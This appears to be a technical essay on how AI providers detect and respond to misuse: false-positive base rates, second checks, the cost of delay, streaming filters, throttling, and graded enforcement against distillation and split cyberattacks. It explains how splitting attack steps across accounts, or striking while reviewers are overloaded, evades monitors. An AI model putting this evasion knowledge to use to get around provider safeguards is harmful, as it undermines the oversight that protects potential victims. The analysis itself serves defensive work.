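The main argument against instant blocking is that most alarms are false. Axelsson showed why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using a hypothetical small computer network that writes a million log records a day. If two intrusions a day affect ten records each, one record in 50,000 is hostile. Even if a detector caught every hostile record and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false.

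Lower recall makes little difference. If the detector caught only 70% of the hostile records, the share of alarms that are correct would fall from about 66% to 58%. The false positive rate matters much more because harmless records are so common.

The same thing happens with AI traffic. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are hostile, and a detector catches 85% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 85 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are right. At a false positive rate of 4.3%, it raises almost 43,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 500 is right. The cross-account monitor had that false positive rate when it caught 85% of simulated campaigns, although those figures count campaigns and conversations, not sessions.

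Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

odds that an alarm is right = odds that a session is hostile × (recall / false positive rate)

With the lower false positive rate, the odds that an alarm is correct are 1/9,999 × 0.85/0.001, or about 0.085 to 1. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the provider would need a false positive rate of about one in 106,000.

By the same formula, instant action is safer when a larger share of sessions is hostile. Suppose the provider applies the same detector only to a group of new accounts that share payment cards, and one in 100 of their sessions is hostile. If the error rates stay the same, about 90% of the alarms will be correct. The provider could block quickly within this group and act more slowly on alarms from everyone else. But it would have to measure the error rates again for the group, since a detector that works well on ordinary customers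 may do worse on students or resellers.

Published false positive rates can be hard to use in this calculation. The Alan Turing Institute puts the rate for anomaly detection at "often 20-40%" but gives no source and doesn't define the rate. If it means the share of harmless sessions flagged, a provider with a million harmless sessions would get at least 200,000 false alarms. If it means the share of alarms that are false, most alarms would be correct.

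### A second check

The provider can run a second check on every session the first detector flags. Suppose this check flags 90% of hostile sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's.

| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 0.1% false positive rate | 85 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The same, followed by the second check | 77 | 10 | 88% |
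| One check, 4.3% false positive rate | 85 | 42,996 | 0.2% |
| The same, followed by the second check | 77 | 430 | 15% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms but misses about eight more attacks. If a provider starts with a false positive rate of 4.3%, more than five in six of the remaining alarms would still be false.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the two checks make independent errors. A student practising for a security competition, for example, may trigger both checks for the same reason. If the second check also flagged 20% of the harmless sessions that the first had wrongly flagged, 200 false alarms would remain in the 0.1% case, and 28% of alarms would be correct instead of 88%.

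Two language models that read the same prompt are likely to share some mistakes. Payment records or a phone call to the customer provide evidence that the prompt doesn't contain. But getting this evidence usually takes longer, which is one reason the provider can't always be both fast and accurate.

Repeated alarms have the same problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. An AI provider might, for example, wait for a second alarm about the same account before acting. If the errors were independent and the false positive rate were 0.1%, requiring a second alarm would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to nearly 99%. But if a customer's ordinary work caused the first false alarm, the same work will probably cause another.

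### What a delay costs

The harm done before a provider stops an attack is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to gather evidence, decide and act:

L = hλ × (G + D + A)

Here h is the harm from each attack request, λ is the number of attack requests per hour, and G, D and A are the hours spent gathering evidence, deciding and acting. If a detector needs n attack requests before it can raise an alarm, then G = n/λ, and the formula becomes:

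L = h × [n + λ(D + A)]

A detector that needs 75 attack requests to raise an alarm lets those 75 through whether they arrive in a minute or a month. The attacker's speed affects only what happens after the alarm.

A window of 1,500 requests with a 5% attacker share contains 75 attack requests, and the MMD test can't raise an alarm until the window is full. Suppose the provider then takes a day to review the alarm and ban the accounts:

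| Attack requests per hour | Time to fill the window | Attack requests answered before the alarm | Answered during the review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 hours | 75 | 24 | 99 |
| 100 | 45 minutes | 75 | 2,400 | 2,475 |
| 10,000 | 27 seconds | 75 | 240,000 | 240,075 |

In the fastest campaign, nearly all the loss occurs during the review, so a better detector would hardly help. An automatic ban within a minute of the alarm would reduce the total from 240,075 requests to about 242. In the slowest campaign, the provider gains more from a detector that needs fewer requests to raise the alarm, such as one that also uses account records.

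The figures in the table apply when the first window raises the alarm. That is realistic for the attacks Liu and colleagues found easiest to detect, but in their hardest cases the test caught only 4% of windows at this attacker share. If each window had an independent 4% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker would get an average of 1,875 requests through by the time one did.

Smaller windows fill sooner, but they can make detection slower. With windows of 100 requests, recall at a 5% attacker share was 1.2%, so the attacker would get an average of about 417 requests through before an alarm. With windows of 1,500 requests, recall was 74.4%, and the average would be about 101. The small window is better when attack requests make up at least a quarter of the traffic. A provider could run both sizes at once, though it would have to count the false alarms from both.

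### Harm from one answer and harm from thousands

Providers must stop an answer before it reaches the user if it would do damage immediately. For example, if a model gives someone usable instructions for a chemical weapon, that person still has them after the provider bans the account an hour later.

Distillation is different because each answer contributes very little. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 125,000 an hour. A provider that took two hours to ban the accounts, about as long as Anthropic's fastest reported bans, would let through about 250,000 exchanges, less than 0.2% of the 151 million the campaign collected. A ten-day review at the same rate would let through 30 million, about a fifth of the total. The provider can therefore spend an hour or two confirming its suspicions with little harm, but waiting a week would let through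 a substantial share of the data.

Much of the harm in a cyberattack comes late, when the attacker steals data or damages systems after exploring the network and gaining access. In tests by Brown and colleagues, when an attack was split into steps within one conversation, a standard monitor typically caught it while the attacker was still gaining access. When the attacker spread the steps over separate accounts, it could carry out nearly the whole exploit before the monitor caught it. A provider can let the first suspicious request through, but it needs to act before the damaging steps. If the attacker sends several requests per second, there may be no time for a person to review the case.

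The provider also has to weigh the harm from waiting against the cost of a mistaken block. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, H the further harm an attacker would do during the review, and C the cost of blocking a harmless customer during that time. Blocking at once is worthwhile if:

pH > (1 − p)C

This is the same as:

H/C > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms for each correct one. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, blocking immediately would be worthwhile only if waiting did at least about 12 times as much harm as a mistaken block. At 4.3%, waiting would have to do about 500 times as much harm. With an independent second check added to the 0.1% detector, blocking would be worthwhile even if waiting did only about a seventh as much harm as a mistaken block.

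A provider can reasonably accept many mistaken blocks to prevent one answer about a biological weapon, but shutting down hundreds of businesses to prevent a few thousand answers about spreadsheets is much harder to justify. Nobody can measure H precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough because the harms differ so much.

### Answers already on their way

Most chatbots and many API applications stream their answers, so users see the words as the model generates them. A filter that waits for the complete answer must either delay the whole answer or withdraw harmful text after the user has seen it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes a monitor that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. It notes that earlier detectors used in this way tended to stop harmful answers late, because they were less accurate on fragments than on complete answers.

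Microsoft lets customers choose between two filtering modes. By default, it holds the text briefly and releases it in chunks after filtering. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately, and the filter's result can lag by up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 to 200 words. When the feature was new, Microsoft (2023) warned that users might receive some harmful text before the filter detected it, and it required customers to apply for approval. It later opened the mode to all customers.

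A lag of 1,000 characters hardly matters for distillation, where one answer among millions has little value. It could matter a great deal for an answer about a pathogen, because the most useful detail might fit in one sentence.

Another approach is to predict how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a filter trained on partial answers. For each partial answer, StreamGuard's developers generated several possible continuations and measured how harmful they were. The filter then learned to estimate this expected harm from the partial answer alone, so nobody had to mark the exact word at which an answer became harmful.

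A version with 8 billion parameters scored 81.9 out of 100 on F1 for streamed answers, only slightly higher than the 80.4 of an existing filter of the same size. A version with 1 billion parameters, built on a Gemma model, had a miss rate of 3.5%. Intervening earlier also means judging from less text, so a provider would need to know how often the forecast stops an answer that would have been harmless.

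### How much slower the checks are

The Alan Turing Institute estimates, again without citing a source, that real-time anomaly detection adds 5 to 20 milliseconds to each request. People would not notice this in a chat. An AI agent that makes 200 requests one after another would take one to four seconds longer, which is still acceptable for most work.

More careful checks cause the larger delays. The cross-account monitor built by Brown and colleagues noticeably delays about 1% of traffic. If those delays fell at random, an agent that sends 200 requests would have an 87% chance of being delayed at least once. In practice, they fall mostly on work that looks suspicious, so a security company's agents would probably be delayed much more often than most other agents.

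The MMD test takes only about a second per window, so most of its delay comes from waiting for requests to arrive. A gateway that receives one request a second takes 25 minutes to fill a window of 1,500, and one that receives a request a minute takes 25 hours. A large provider might fill it in a few seconds. The test could therefore work almost in real time for a large provider, while a customer with little traffic might not get a result until the next day.

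Careful checks also use more computing power, so providers often run them only on requests that a less demanding check has flagged. Kramár and colleagues trace this kind of cascade to 2001 work on object detection, in which a first stage that used little computing power rejected most image regions that did not contain the object. Human review can be the last and most expensive stage.

### The people who review alarms

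Suppose a million sessions arrive each day and an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm. A detector with 85% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would create about 181 hours of review a day, enough to occupy 23 analysts full time. With a 4.3% false positive rate, the provider would need almost 900 analysts. Adding the independent second check to the 0.1% detector would reduce the work to about 14 hours a day, which two analysts could handle.

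An analyst may be able to read a conversation in ten minutes, but not work out who controls 3,000 accounts. The first alarm about a campaign might take a week to investigate, but after that an analyst could deal with related alarms in seconds.

Tired reviewers also miss real attacks. Axelsson thought most operators would already have lost faith in a detector if only half of its alarms were right. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because no one had yet run such experiments in computer security. In his example, a detector raises 100 false alarms a day for two real intrusions, so only about 2% of its alarms are right, and he expected the security officer to ignore it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lucas Layman and William Roden to support the view that large numbers of alarms burden analysts and make a detector less useful.

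Axelsson also repeats the old advice that burglars should try to get past an alarm during business hours, because guards who are used to false alarms then will be slower to react. Attackers have a similar opportunity in the week after a model launch. Harmless customers are trying new things and setting off alarms, so reviewers are likely to be busy and sceptical.

An automatic block avoids the queue, but every false alarm then blocks a harmless customer. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per session, a harmless customer who starts 20 sessions a day would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, if the errors were random. At 4.3%, the chance would be 58% on the first day. Banning customers after every alarm would soon remove many of the provider's most active ones.

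A block can affect far more people than the user who caused it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if a customer doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. One user of an app could then take it offline for everyone. If the customer does supply identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

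OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may flag legitimate security research and defensive work. It expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic but gives no error rate. Notebookcheck reported that the checks on GPT-6 Astra can mistake harmless work for misuse and slow it down. These mistakes probably affect mostly security researchers, who are among those with the most to gain from such a model.

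### Responses short of a ban

The provider can start with a response short of a ban that causes a harmless customer little trouble, then become stricter as the evidence grows.

**Holding the answer.** OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding an answer as a first step with mild consequences. When OpenAI suspects that a user is breaking its rules, it may delay the stream while it runs more checks. The user gets the answer a little late if it passes and sees none of it if it fails. This is close to ideal for a single dangerous answer, since a false alarm at the first check delays the answer by a few seconds and a correct one prevents the harm. It works less well when a harmful task is split between accounts, because the missing evidence may not arrive until the next day.

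In June 2026, OpenAI said that a high volume of risky requests about biology or cybersecurity could lead to extra checks on every request from the same account to certain models, including requests on other subjects. The checks are temporary unless new risky activity extends them. This lets earlier probing affect, to some extent, how the provider handles later requests. OpenAI also let users retry a delayed request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without the extra checks. By July, the checks covered ChatGPT as well as the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

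The weaker model is a sensible compromise for many harmless customers, who get an answer immediately. It also gives a distiller less valuable training data, but it would still complete the ordinary parts of a harmful task.

**Slowing the account down.** Throttling temporarily lowers an account's rate limit, which reduces λ in the delay formula while the provider reviews the case. For the campaign that sends 10,000 requests an hour, cutting the rate to a tenth would let through 24,000 requests during a one-day review instead of 240,000. A harmless customer would be disrupted for the day but could keep its most important work running.

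Distillation accounts often stay far below the standard limit, so the provider would have to set the new limit below each account's recent use and apply it to every account it believes to be connected. No published experiment has measured how well this works against distillers or how many harmless customers it drives away.

After an alarm, the provider can ask the customer to verify their identity, document their business or explain an unusual workload. The answer is useful because it is partly independent of the prompts. As an invented example, suppose 90% of harmless customers and 20% of attackers would pass the check within a day. Failing it would then be eight times as common among attackers (80% against 10%). If the odds that the alarm was right were 0.085 to 1 before the check, a failure would raise them to 0.68 to 1, or a probability of about 40%. A missed deadline shouldn't lead to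 an automatic ban, because the customer is still probably harmless and may just be on holiday.

OpenAI does a version of this in advance. Security professionals can apply for reviewed access to its cyber models, and approval covers only a particular person or service, project and model. A provider that has already reviewed a company's work has less reason to treat that company's exploit research as an anomaly.

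**Pausing an action.** Some AI agents can change files or send commands as well as write text. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed action with the approved scope, and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. The agent can keep reading and planning during the pause. If no reviewer is available, the program should refuse the action. This protection depends on the developer, so it won't stop an attacker who runs their own agent.

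**Checking alongside the request.** A slower monitor can run alongside the request without making the user wait, and alert someone if it finds a problem. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra this way for misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. This would also suit statistical tests and searches for connected accounts, because their evidence builds up over time. The monitor can't take back an answer already sent, but its findings can change how the provider treats the account's next request.

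Providers can also use two alarm thresholds. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are hostile, and a very strict threshold catches 40 of them while wrongly flagging ten harmless ones. Four in five of those alarms are correct, so an immediate suspension with a quick appeal might be acceptable. Sessions that cross only the lower threshold could be held, throttled or reviewed.

OpenAI's longer procedure combines several of these responses. When an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days later, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. This gives an honest company time to find the user responsible, but seven days would also be enough for an attacker to finish most of the campaigns discussed here, so the milder measures need to work during that week.

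Some enforcement actions are difficult to undo. OpenAI completely blocks an individual user only when it is highly confident of a violation, and it says it currently cannot unblock a user's identifier. A mistaken block is therefore much more serious than a delayed answer. For cyber models, suspensions last seven days, and a customer can ask support to restore access sooner.

OpenAI applies additional blocks to individual requests from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and an error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. OpenAI probably adds these blocks because it has less stored text to review later, which gives it a stronger reason to act in real time.

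However, graded responses such as a delay, a lower limit or a request for documents can alert attackers that the provider has noticed them. They can then change their prompts or move to other accounts before the provider has mapped the network. It may be worth letting a distillation campaign collect answers for another hour in order to ban all the accounts together, but not letting an attack on a hospital continue that long.

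### Matching the response to the pattern

The table assumes that the provider has only moderate evidence at first. Strong evidence would justify going straight to the last column.

| Pattern | When the harm occurs | Response while the evidence is weak | Response after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many accounts collect answers for distillation | Gradually, over thousands or millions of answers | Slow the connected accounts and review them within hours | Ban the whole group at once |
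| Someone splits a cyberattack between sessions or accounts | Mostly in the later steps | Hold high-risk requests while a second model reads the related ones | Suspend the accounts quickly and warn possible victims |
| Someone repeatedly tries to get a dangerous answer | As soon as one attempt succeeds | Stop each flagged answer and check the account's other requests more closely | Block the user and add the method to the filters |
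| Traffic on a new model looks unusual, with no other sign of misuse | Unknown, and often there is none | Keep serving the requests and review a sample | Update the baseline or open an investigation |

The evidence is strongest for stopping individual dangerous answers, because Anthropic and Google have tested classifiers on real traffic. It is weaker for holding parts of a split attack, since the tests used simulated campaigns. The advice to slow down suspected distillers is based mainly on the delay formula.

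Providers could settle much of this with data they already have. They could start by reviewing a random sample of alarms and publishing the share that were right. If 8% of all alarms were right, a sample of 400 would measure that share to within about 2.6 percentage points. Counting appeals is a poor substitute, because some harmless customers leave without complaining and some attackers appeal.

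To find out whether two checks make independent mistakes, a provider can run the second check on a random sample of harmless sessions and on the harmless sessions that the first check flagged. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of the random sample but 20% of the sessions flagged by the first, the mistakes are not independent, and the second check is much less useful than the 1% rate suggests.

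A provider could measure the effect of delay by planting test campaigns that run at different speeds. For each one, it would record how many requests got through before the alarm, between the alarm and the decision, and between the decision and the ban. It could use these counts to decide whether to spend money on a faster detector, more reviewers or better tools for finding connected accounts.

Comparing the responses would take a randomised trial. The provider could randomly assign moderately suspicious accounts to a throttle, an identity check or closer monitoring, leaving out any case that might involve a weapon or an attack in progress. It would then compare how many answers the confirmed attackers obtained and how many harmless customers cut their use or left. The trial would have to be large. If 8% of 1,000 flagged accounts belonged to attackers, each response would be tried on only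 about 27 attacker accounts. The provider would also have to put connected accounts in the same group, leaving even fewer independent cases.
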